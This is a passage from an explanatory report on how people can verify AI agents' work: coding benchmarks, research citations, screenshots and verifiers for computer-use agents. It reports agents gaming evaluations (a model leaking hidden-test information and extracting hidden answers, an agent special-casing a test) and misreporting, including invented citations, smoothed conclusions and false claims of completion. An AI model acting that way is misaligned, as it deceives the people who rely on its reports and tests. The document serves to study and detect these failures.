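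This time OpenAI also reported tests that were too lenient. In 9.4% of all the benchmark's tasks, human reviewers judged that the main fault was tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The agents' review put this figure at 4.1%. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks were broken, these models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests, good guesses about unstated requirements and copying could each explain some of these passes. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

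Outside tests are therefore less conclusive than they look, whether they pass or fail. If the login fix fails a colleague's test, the developer should read the failure message before sending the work back, because the test may require a function name that the colleague had in mind.

### Code that passes and code that maintainers accept

Code can also pass good tests and still be unfit to merge. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written pull requests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one. The study covers five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

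Maintainers sometimes disagree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests.

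Not all of the rejected half were wrong. Maintainers rejected some for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or did not fix the problem. The study favored the models in that maintainers ignored whether a pull request included its own tests. It also put them at a disadvantage, because the agents had a single attempt and couldn't respond to comments as a human contributor would. Newer models might do better.

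METR also checked whether the tests had rejected valid patches. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. OpenAI's figure of 59.4% is much higher, but the two results are hard to compare because OpenAI audited the problems that were hardest for models, while METR's sample was small and came from three projects.

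### When the agent works around the tests

An agent that can find out what the tests check may pass them without doing the task. METR (2026) encountered this in June while measuring the length of tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On its standard harness, it detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

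The model's score depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range its tasks can measure |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It also says the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post, though METR says it did not change its conclusions in response.

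On the login task, an agent that could read the new test might add a line that accepts "Anna@Example.com" but no other address with capitals. The test would fail on the old code and pass on the new. It would also cover the changed line and catch a mutant that removed that line. To find the problem, the developer would have to read the diff or try an address that the agent had never seen.

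## Do citations let readers verify an agent's research report?

A delegator can test an agent's code by running it, but can't test a research report that way. Readers check a report based on web searches mainly through its citations, which are usually links to web pages. The agent did not write those pages, but it chose them and wrote the sentences that cite them, and it can make mistakes at either step.

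### One claim, three checks

Suppose the owner of the online shop asks an agent whether customers should log in through an emailed link instead of a password. The report says that "38% of online shoppers have abandoned a purchase because they forgot their password", followed by a link. The claim and the survey behind it are invented, but they show the three levels at which a citation can hold:

- **The link opens.** If the address returns an error, the page may have moved, or it may never have existed.
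- **The page is on the topic.** An article about how criminals steal passwords would open, but it would say nothing about abandoned purchases.
- **The page supports the claim.** Suppose the link leads to a survey of 1,200 shoppers. It found that 212 of them had forgotten a password in the past year, and that 38% of those 212 had given up a purchase. That is 81 people, or about 7% of the shoppers surveyed.

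The sentence passes the first two checks and fails the third. A reader who opens the survey and stops at "38%" in a heading would probably miss the error, and the owner might rebuild the login to solve a problem that affects 7% of shoppers.

A claim can also pass all three checks and still be false because the cited page is wrong. The survey might come from a company that sells password-free logins. According to the survey article *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark tests the whole chain from claim to citation to source passage to source reliability.

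### How often the page supports the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers automated the three checks in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026). They gave 14 models 130 research questions from two collections, BrowseComp and *DeepResearch Bench* (2025). A program extracted each cited sentence from the reports and recorded whether the cited page opened. A language model then judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence. A citation failed the last check if the page contradicted the claim or did not contain it, or if the verdict was uncertain. The table shows eight of the 14 models.

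| Model | Link opens | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

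Cited links opened more than 94% of the time for 12 of the 14 models, but support for the cited claims ranged from 24% to 77%. Newer models did not always do better: GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored below Opus 4.5.

A working link to a relevant page is therefore only weak evidence that the page supports the claim. If every page that supported a claim was also on topic, then of every 100 GPT-5.4 citations, about 48 had a relevant page that supported the claim, 46 had a relevant page that did not, and six had an irrelevant page. The page was relevant for all of the supported claims and 88% of the unsupported ones, so finding a relevant page raises the odds that the claim is supported by a factor of only about 1.1.

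The researchers also varied the maximum number of tool calls, which limits how much an agent can search and read.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: page supports the claim | Claude Opus 4.6: page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Links still opened and pages stayed on topic at every search length, so a reader who checked only those two things would see no difference between the shortest and longest searches. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts as the number of sources grows. They did not test this directly, and longer searches might also lead to more specific claims, which are harder to support.

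The exact support rates are uncertain. The researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand. For the topic check, they cut each page to 5,000 characters. They do not state this limit for the support check, but if it applied there too, the judge would have missed any evidence further down the page. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a page could fail for a sentence it was not meant to support. Other methods give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that citation accuracy in DeepResearch Bench was 78% to 94%, depending on the system.

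### Conclusions stronger than their sources

A sentence can mislead even when the cited source gives it some support. Suppose the agent's report concludes that emailed login links increase sales, and cites an article about a shop where they did. If the article also reports that sales fell among customers who used phones, it supports only part of the conclusion.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* and test more recent models for it. Their program extracts the main conclusions from a report. One agent then searches all the cited documents for evidence that supports each conclusion, and a second searches for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge model compares the two sets of evidence and scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The researchers treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading.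 The table gives results for 63 to 65 reports per system.

| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST (open source) | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu (open source) | 61.3% | 7.1% |
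| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

In one severe case, a report claimed that a type of image-recognition model needs substantially fewer parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) than its rivals and is less prone to overfitting (learning its training examples too closely to handle new ones). The cited documents showed savings in particular comparisons, but also showed that such models often have as many parameters or more, and can overfit more when training data are scarce. Questions that asked which of two approaches was more promising tended to produce more smoothing, perhaps because they push the agent to pick a winner and drop the qualifications.

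Two people scored 73 of the conclusions to test the judge. One agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more, so the shares in the table may be too high. But the two people gave the same score only 58% of the time, so the scores depend heavily on individual judgment. The differences between systems are large enough that the ranking of the best and worst is probably sound.

One cause may be that the agents rarely opened the documents they cited. Their traces show that Luna opened only 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%) and Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%), so a citation does not mean the agent read the page. Luna worked almost entirely from search-result excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, so it may never have seen the qualifications further down the page.

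The researchers then gave each model the full text of the documents it had cited, an instruction to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, or both.

| Share of conclusions scoring 3 or more | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 29% | 61% |
| With the instruction | 26% | 44% |
| With the full documents | 23% | 51% |
| With both | 12% | 25% |

The combination more than halved the share for both models. A delegator can add such an instruction to any request, but it works much better when the agent also reads its sources.

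### Links to pages that never existed

Language models have long invented references. In 2023 a New York court sanctioned a lawyer who had submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Searching the web reduces the problem but does not remove it. Rao and colleagues cite a test of 13 models, mostly studied without search, that found rates of invented references from 14% to 95% across models. They estimate a rate of 3% to 13% for ten models and agents that could search.

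Researchers tested whether each web address in a report worked, and looked up those that didn't in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They called an address stale if the archive had a copy, which showed that the page had once existed, and invented if it had none. The archive is incomplete, so some of the pages counted as invented may have been real.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate of invented web addresses, 3.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest, 13.3%. Together, the two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight ordinary models with search. The agents' combined rate was high mainly because Gemini supplied nearly three-quarters of their addresses. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than most of the ordinary models, so long research runs do not necessarily produce more invented addresses.

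If a dead link is stale, a reader can still check the claim against the archived copy, but an invented address has no archived copy. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's agent were stale. All the dead links from four other OpenAI models were invented, which suggests that these models wrote some addresses without taking them from search results. The share of dead links also varied by subject. In a separate test with expert questions, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on medicine were dead, compared with 4.0% on mathematics. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may invent fewer addresses.

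### Where a team of agents loses the source

Many research systems divide the work among several agents. Searchers condense web pages, researchers combine the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. In the shop example, a searcher might copy the survey's sentence about the 212 shoppers correctly, a researcher might shorten it to "38% gave up a purchase after forgetting a password", and the orchestrator might turn that into 38% of all shoppers, with the same link cited at every stage.

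Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced such errors in three open-source systems by comparing each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received. They distinguished four errors:

- The agent's material does not support the sentence.
- The sentence relies on material that had no citation.
- The agent drops the citation altogether.
- The agent keeps some of the necessary citations but not all.

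In Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8% of the sampled excerpts that searchers took from single pages were wrong, while 70.8% of the sentences in the researchers' notes contained an error. The orchestrator made errors in 30.9% of its sentences, but it introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports, partly because many faulty notes never reached them. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors were citation errors, where the material supported the sentence but its citation was missing or incomplete. A reader who checks such a sentence may wrongly conclude that it is false.

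TrajectoryKit, which ran on a smaller model, failed differently. Its orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and cited a source that did not contain it. In its reports, only 7.1% of the statements that needed a citation had one that supported them, compared with 58.7% for AI-Q and 28.5% for the third system, MS-Agent.

The study covered 20 research questions and used a language model as judge. The judge's verdicts matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences, so small differences between agents mean little, but the difference between 3.8% and 70.8% is too large for judging errors to explain.

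### How readers use citations

Checking every citation takes a long time. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) describes reports from Asta, a research assistant by the Allen Institute for AI, that run 1,500 to 4,000 words and typically contain 74 to 78 in-text citations. A reader who spent two minutes on each citation would need about two and a half hours.

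Few readers open even one citation. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the March 2025 browsing data of 900 US adults. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked a link inside it in 1% of visits, according to the passages quoted in the blog post *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% without one. Google called the method flawed and the set of searches unrepresentative, as PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* reports. Searches that trigger a summary may differ from those that do not, which makes the comparison between 8% and 15% questionable but does not affect the 1% figure. That figure may not apply to research reports, though, because someone who commissioned a report has more reason to check its sources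 than someone searching for a quick fact.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, but the students clicked on few references. ChatGPT's references received the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Most satisfaction scores were above 4 out of 5.

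Readers may pay more attention to citations with practice. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, analysed user logs from Asta, an AI research tool, from February to August 2025. A citation in Asta's reports opens a card with an excerpt from the paper, so users can compare it with the sentence that cites it without visiting the paper's page. Users moved back and forth between the reports and the cited evidence, and engaged more with citations as they gained experience.

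Citations may raise trust even when nobody opens them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned them to see zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw links from a web search on the answer, while others saw random links from earlier participants' questions.

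On a ten-point scale, trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five could be due to chance. The researchers report that trust rose even with random citations, but that rise was only 0.13 points, because citations added 0.39 points in their analysis and randomness took away 0.27. The analysis also treats each participant's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. The experiment is better evidence that citations raise trust than that random citations do.

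Participants checked the citations in 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), where "checked" meant only that they moved the mouse over the citation number and saw the web address. Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Doubtful readers may check more often, or checking may create doubt, and the experiment can't separate the two because participants decided when to check. People who checked a random citation did not trust the next answers significantly less, so even if they noticed that the source was irrelevant, it did not make them more careful.

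### Quotations, narrower links and automatic checks

An exact quotation with its location makes the third check much faster. If the shop's report had quoted the survey's words, "of the 212 respondents who forgot a password, 38% abandoned a purchase", and given the page number, the owner could have seen the mismatch without opening the survey. Models also invent quotations, a failure that Rao and colleagues observed but did not measure, but a program can check for this by searching the page for the quoted words. Having the software copy the passage from the stored page is safer than having the model retype it. The low error rate for single-page excerpts in AI-Q supports this.

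An agent can support its sentence with a genuine quotation that omits context, such as a warning two paragraphs later in the same article. A report could reduce this problem by also quoting the strongest passage against each main conclusion, but the reader would still depend on the agent to find that passage.

Linking sources to each sentence rather than each paragraph shows the reader which statement a source is meant to support. This helps least when a sentence combines sources. Singha Roy and colleagues found a report that claimed three techniques together would keep a large model fast. Each technique had saved computing in some setting, but no cited document had tested them together, and a correct link for each technique would not reveal that.

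How an interface displays sources also affects what people read. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), people wrote essays with help from a conversational AI. When the interface hid source content until they clicked, they clicked more and read more often, but included about the same number of citations in their essays.

Programs can do much of the checking, and dead links are the easiest case. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests each address and looks for an archived copy, then let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of links confirmed as broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20%, mostly because sites blocked it or required payment. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.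 The tool also tests only whether a link works, so an agent could replace a dead link with a live page that does not support the sentence.

The harness logs which pages the agent retrieved, information that no later check provides. Hirsch and colleagues used such logs to discard URLs that a system had never retrieved. A report could use the same logs to mark each source as opened in full, seen only as a search excerpt or never retrieved. In the Sonnet 5 reports, 98% of the citations would not be marked as opened in full.

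Judging whether a source supports a claim is error-prone. Rao and colleagues cite SemanticCite, a tool that makes this judgment with 84% accuracy when it can read the source. Suppose a report has 47 sound citations and 31 unsound ones, and the tool is right 84% of the time on both kinds. It would flag 26 of the unsound citations and 8 of the sound ones. The reader would have 34 citations to examine instead of 78, but 5 of the 44 unflagged ones (11%) would still be unsound. A reader with little time could also check a random sample.

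Fixing the system that writes the report may take less work. When Hirsch and colleagues told AI-Q's orchestrator not to use information without a citation, the share of statements with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.6% on 50 questions. Replacing the researcher agents' notes with direct excerpts raised it to 69.7%. The standard errors were three to four points, so the gains are plausible but not firmly established.

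Correcting a report can also make it longer, which gives a reader who wants to check it more to read. Singha Roy and colleagues gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the evidence that the researchers' program had collected and asked the models to revise their reports. The revised reports scored higher on an independent scoring guide, by 4.4 points for Luna and 12.0 for Sonnet 5, but they were two to three times as long.

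## What do screenshots and recordings prove about a computer-use agent?

A computer-use agent operates web pages and other programs with windows and buttons by looking at images of the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes. Its work often leaves no diff or test output, so screenshots or recordings may be the main evidence the delegator gets.

Suppose a shop owner asks a computer-use agent to extend the returns period from 14 to 30 days on the shop's settings page. The agent reports that it has done so and attaches a screenshot in which the field reads "30 days".

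### From screen image to click

The loop is the same as for a coding agent, except that the model works from images of the screen and its tool calls are actions such as a left click at given pixel coordinates. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers, lists 17 such actions. Only two, a screenshot of the whole display and an enlarged view of one region, have to return an image. For most of the others the harness can return just "OK", which confirms that it clicked or typed but not that the action had the intended effect.

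The model can also request several actions in one reply. On the settings page, it might click the field, type "30", click "Save" and take a screenshot, and the trace would then hold one image for four actions. The loop in OpenAI's *Computer use* likewise captures the screen after the harness has run every action in the group. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends letting the model write short programs that operate the interface. The record then contains an image only where the model's program captures one.

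Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes its actions succeeded without checking. It suggests telling the model to take a screenshot after each step, describe it and say whether the step worked. This gives the delegator a fuller record, though the text beside each screenshot is still the agent's own claim.

### Stills, video and session replay

A video of a run shows what happened between screenshots, and session replay lets a reader open the pages again. One kind of replay repeats the agent's recorded actions in a real browser, and another redraws page content that a program saved during the run.

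| Record | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Still | Everything visible at one moment | Earlier and later events, and the parts of the page outside the window |
| Video | The order of events, and messages that appear only briefly | Anything off screen, and the chance to scroll or click |
| Session replay | Pages the reader can explore, with search terms and filters in place | Anything the tool didn't save or can't repeat, and the old content if the tool reloads a page that has since changed |

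A full video shows what happened between screenshots, but watching it at normal speed takes as long as the run did. A short video the agent makes at the end is quicker to watch but shows only what the agent chose to demonstrate.

### What an image leaves open

The owner's screenshot would look the same if the agent had typed "30" and never clicked "Save". Even a confirmation message may come from the page itself rather than the server. In one of OpenAI's programming examples, an agent types a name into a form for visitor badges and clicks a button, and the page displays "Badge ready: Mira". The code behind the button only writes those words on the page, and the example blocks all network requests, so no server receives the name. A screenshot of a real form whose data never reached the server could look just as convincing. The owner would learn more from a screenshot the agent took after reloading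 the settings page, which would then normally show the stored value.

A screenshot may not show filters or search settings. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that ended on a screen of cheap shoes. The harness had also saved the page's accessibility tree, a text description of the contents that browsers provide for screen readers. The tree showed that the agent had opened a keyword search instead of the category page, and that some listed prices were above the price limit.

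The decisive image can also come long before the last one. In another of their cases, a phone agent's answer recommending a park read well, but a map 18 steps before the end showed a closer park.

Some harnesses capture the screen before each action and others after it, so even two images of the same page can differ in what they prove. Sun and colleagues therefore treat an image taken before an action as no better evidence of its result than the agent's own word. If a harness captures the screen only before each action, the record may never show the effect of the last click, which often submits the form.

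### Rebuilding the pages behind an answer

*HANSEL* (June 2026), the interface for checking web agents, uses session replay to deal with hidden filters and overlong records. Its developers first measured how much of a run a reader needs to verify the answer. Two researchers labelled every step as needed or not in 96 runs (22 by OpenAI's o3 and 74 by Claude Sonnet 4) from two public tests.

| Average per run | All | Needed to check the answer |
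|---|---|---|
| Steps | 12.26 | 3.09 (25%) |
| Web pages visited | 5.18 | 2.20 (42%) |

The other steps were mostly scrolling, loading home pages, failed clicks and searches that the agent abandoned. A full log gives them as much space as the steps that matter.

HANSEL gives the log, the question and the agent's answer to GPT-5.4, which selects the pages the answer depends on. HANSEL then opens each page in a live browser window and repeats the agent's clicks, scrolling and filter choices. The reader sees the page as the agent left it, with the relevant passages in red. An ordinary link often loses these settings. In one example, the agent was asked to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. It applied the student filter and sorted by price, but searched in Highland Park, a different city. A reader can see the wrong location, correct it on the rebuilt page and get the right answer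 without setting the filters again.

HANSEL selected 227 of the 497 pages, with a precision of 80.2% and a recall of 86.3% against the researchers' labels. It included about 45 unnecessary pages and left out about 29 of the 211 necessary ones. Omissions are worse, because the missing page may be the one that shows the mistake. The model also sometimes highlighted "evidence" that came from its own reasoning and appeared nowhere on the page.

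Live pages have drawbacks that the user study did not test. If an apartment listing has changed since the run, the reader will be checking the agent's answer against newer prices. A replay that repeats every click could also place an order twice, so the method suits searches better than purchases.

### Faster checking, but not clearly better

Fourteen people then used HANSEL to check answers from web agents. Each did eight tasks, half with HANSEL and half with an ordinary chat display that showed the answer and source links. Both displays also offered the full log. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had five minutes per task to submit the correct answer, either by accepting the agent's or finding their own.

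| | Ordinary display | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on tasks answered correctly | 167.7 seconds | 130.4 seconds |
| Effort, from 1 to 7 | 4.39 | 2.89 |
| Correct answers, all tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Correct answers when the agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| Correct answers when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

Checking took less time and effort, and both savings were statistically significant. Accuracy rose from 42 to 46 correct answers out of 56, but this gain was not significant (p = 0.29). The study had too few participants to rule out a real improvement in accuracy.

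Participants' confidence rose significantly with HANSEL, which is worrying because they still submitted a wrong answer in 9 of the 28 tasks where the agent had made a mistake. Recordings of the sessions suggest that people using the ordinary display often spent their time reading the log and repeating the agent's searches in their own browser. With HANSEL, participants completed half of the correctly answered tasks without leaving the interface, compared with 2 of 42 with the ordinary display.

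Participants probably checked more than they would at home, because a researcher was present and had asked for correct answers. They also operated the interface by remote control, and six said the embedded pages were too small to read, so HANSEL might save more time in normal use. All the tasks had one right answer, unlike a task such as choosing a restaurant.

A lack of evidence pages can also be informative. One agent was asked for the wheelchair-accessible bar closest to a museum in Philadelphia and answered from "domain knowledge", the term used in its log, without looking it up. HANSEL would show no evidence pages for that answer, so the reader would know that nothing in the run supported it.

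### Programs that judge recorded runs

Developers need verdicts on thousands of runs, so they have other models judge the recordings. These judges show how much a model can establish from a given set of images. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares its own judge, the Universal Verifier, with two established ones. The judge from the WebVoyager test reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer. WebJudge picks out a few relevant screenshots and reads them with the list of actions.

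The Universal Verifier first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, so it can't tailor them to what the agent did. It then rates every screenshot against every criterion and examines the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. It scores the run once from the agent's text and actions and again with the screenshots. If the two scores differ, the agent may have invented something. A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 calls to a language model.

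The researchers tested the judges on runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model. Colleagues labelled 140 of the runs, and outside annotators labelled 106.

| Judge and the model behind it | Failed runs judged successful (140 runs / 106 runs) | Successful runs judged failed (140 runs / 106 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
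| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

On the 106 runs, a verdict of success from WebVoyager's original judge has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 (0.88 ÷ 0.60), close to the weak signal in the earlier invented example. The Universal Verifier's ratio is about 8.6, near that of the strong signal, but it rejects almost a third of the runs that people considered successful. The team refined the verifier on the 140 runs, so the 8% from the 106 runs is a better guide to its errors than the 1% from the 140. The published figures imply that only about 17 of the 106 runs succeeded, so the final column is rough for that set.

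Switching the older judges to GPT-5.2 greatly reduced their false passes, but on the 140 runs it also made them reject about half of the good work. Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier's advantage comes mostly from how it handles the evidence.

Images are particularly good at exposing claims that contradict what was on the screen. One agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the page in the agent's own screenshot gave 2.8%, and the Universal Verifier detected the discrepancy.

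People who had the whole recording missed many such errors. The outside annotators first judged each run without the verifier's help, then saw its verdict and reasons. They changed about one in six of their judgments, and 31 of the 34 changes were from success to failure. One annotator trusted an agent that applied all the right filters to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911, until the verifier pointed out a cheaper car still visible in the results. In another run, the annotator assumed that some UPS locations offered the services the agent listed because those services sounded normal, but no screenshot showed them. Annotators may have deferred to the verifier in some cases, so the changes do not prove that it was right each time, but anyone can check a specific claim like the one about the cheaper car against the screenshot.

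### Checking the machine after the run

A judge with only a recording cannot check anything the harness didn't capture. VeriCUA (October 2026) can also inspect the phone or computer as the agent left it. It first explores the device to learn where the apps keep their data, then writes its list of requirements. It checks these by taking new screenshots, reading files and querying the apps' databases. It treats stored data as lasting evidence and uses the current screen only as corroboration. The agent's own completion message can prompt a check but cannot satisfy a requirement. If the evidence is inconclusive, VeriCUA gives no verdict.

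In one Android test, an agent was asked to record one video but recorded three, then reported that it had finished. A judge that saw the final screenshot accepted the run, and so did a checking program that a model had written for the task. The final screenshot could easily look the same after one clip or three. VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media store, its index of photos and videos. It can count new files because it compares the phone's storage with a record from before the run, which also helps find side effects. Some users would be happy to delete the two extra clips, but VeriCUA requires exactly one video.

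Judges can also fail an agent that did its task correctly. Both rival judges failed an agent asked to queue media in a particular order, although the player's database showed the right items in the right order.

Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with the judge that saw only the final screenshot, using Gemini 3 Flash for both judges and for the agents.

| Test | Judge | Successful runs passed | Failed runs passed | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
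|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | Final screenshot | 69.7% | 15.4% | 4.5 |
| | VeriCUA | 87.9% | 7.7% | 11.4 |
| OSWorld (desktop computer) | Final screenshot | 75.0% | 27.9% | 2.7 |
| | VeriCUA | 71.3% | 13.9% | 5.1 |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | Final screenshot | 60.0% | 24.8% | 2.4 |
| | VeriCUA | 60.0% | 5.4% | 11.1 |

VeriCUA left 18% to 30% of the runs undecided, and the table counts these as not passed. The reference answers came from the tests' own scoring programs, which make mistakes. On OSWorld, the researchers attribute about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false passes to scoring programs that had wrongly failed good work. The screenshot judge's false passes may include some of the same cases.

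On AndroidWorld, the researchers also ran VeriCUA on images alone, without access to stored data. It reached a verdict on 45% of the runs instead of 82%, but it passed three failed runs in both cases. On recorded web runs, VeriCUA's exploration reached a verdict on 33% from screenshots alone and 75% when it also had the accessibility trees.

When VeriCUA has only a recording, its advantage depends on the model it is compared with. On 284 difficult recordings, it was right 70.4% of the time, against 57.0% for a single call to the same Gemini model and 69.7% for a single call to the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. On the full set of 1,019 recordings, Opus was right more often than VeriCUA, at 89.7% against 87.2%.

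Few delegators could use VeriCUA as it stands, because it needs deep access to the device, and the decisive data for a website are usually on someone else's server. It also takes about 100 seconds per run on AndroidWorld, even with a fast model. The shop's owner can more simply open the shop's public returns page in another browser and see whether it says 30 days.

### What products hand over

*Capabilities*, the documentation for the coding product Cursor, describes agents that each have their own virtual desktop. They can open the software they have built, click through it, and produce screenshots, videos and references to logs. Cursor attaches these to the pull request so a reviewer can check the change without installing it. In *Cursor agents can now control their own computers*, Nelle and Robbins say the aim is to let people "quickly validate" the work.

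A video of Anna logging in would raise the same doubts as a passing test of the login fix, and the agent may not have recorded one. According to a reply to *Cursor iOS doesn’t create demo videos*, a post on Cursor's forum, agents do not always record a demonstration and do so more reliably when asked. A delegator can therefore infer little from a missing video about whether the feature works.

What the images can show depends on what the delegator asks for. The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, suggests asking it to click through every tab of an app and capture any error it finds. This directs the agent to look for failures, whereas asking for a demo encourages it to record a successful run. But if the agent returns no error images, the delegator can't tell whether every tab worked or the agent skipped some. An image of each tab would settle that, as long as the images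 aren't blank.

OpenAI's guide tells developers to check the saved result before reporting success. Its sample booking application lets a person watch the browser, take control and approve the submission. The application itself then checks the saved fields as well as the confirmation, so this check does not depend on which screenshot the agent chooses.

### The privacy cost of recording

The owner's agent works in the shop's administration pages, which also list customers' names, addresses and orders. Screenshots taken on the way to the returns setting may show any of these details, and a continuous video would capture all that appear on screen.

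The images also leave the owner's computer. OpenAI's guide says that its software sends page text or screenshots to the company, and that the setting its examples use to turn off storage "does not remove every form of data retention". If another company hosts the browser, that company's data policy also applies. Microsoft warns that its computer-use tool carries significant security and privacy risks. On a Mac, Claude Code needs the Screen Recording permission to see the display, where the user may have other windows open.

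Cursor can place images directly in a pull request's description on GitHub if the user turns this on, which creates another copy of the evidence. GitHub requires these images to have public web addresses, so Cursor uses long ones that nobody could guess. Anyone who obtains an address could presumably open the image without logging in.

OpenAI advises developers to give the agent a fresh browser profile or an isolated desktop, and to keep passwords out of page text and screenshots. A test copy of the shop with invented customers would protect real customers' data, but it could show only that the agent can make the change, not that it changed the live site. A single screenshot of the public returns page is better evidence of the live change than a video of the whole run, and it contains no customer data.

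## Can people find errors by reading an agent's trace?

A trace records the steps between screenshots, including commands that never appear on a screen. A delegator who reads it can in principle find mistakes that the report and the diff leave out, but few people read a whole trace. The 17 developers interviewed for *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Dhanorkar et al., 2026) mostly relied on spot-checks and rules of thumb.

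### What a trace contains

Most tracing software divides a run into spans. A span is one unit of activity, such as a model call or tool call, with a start time, an end time and a link to the larger span that contains it. The table shows an invented excerpt from the login task, in which spans 4.1 to 4.6 belong to span 4.

| Span | Input | Result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
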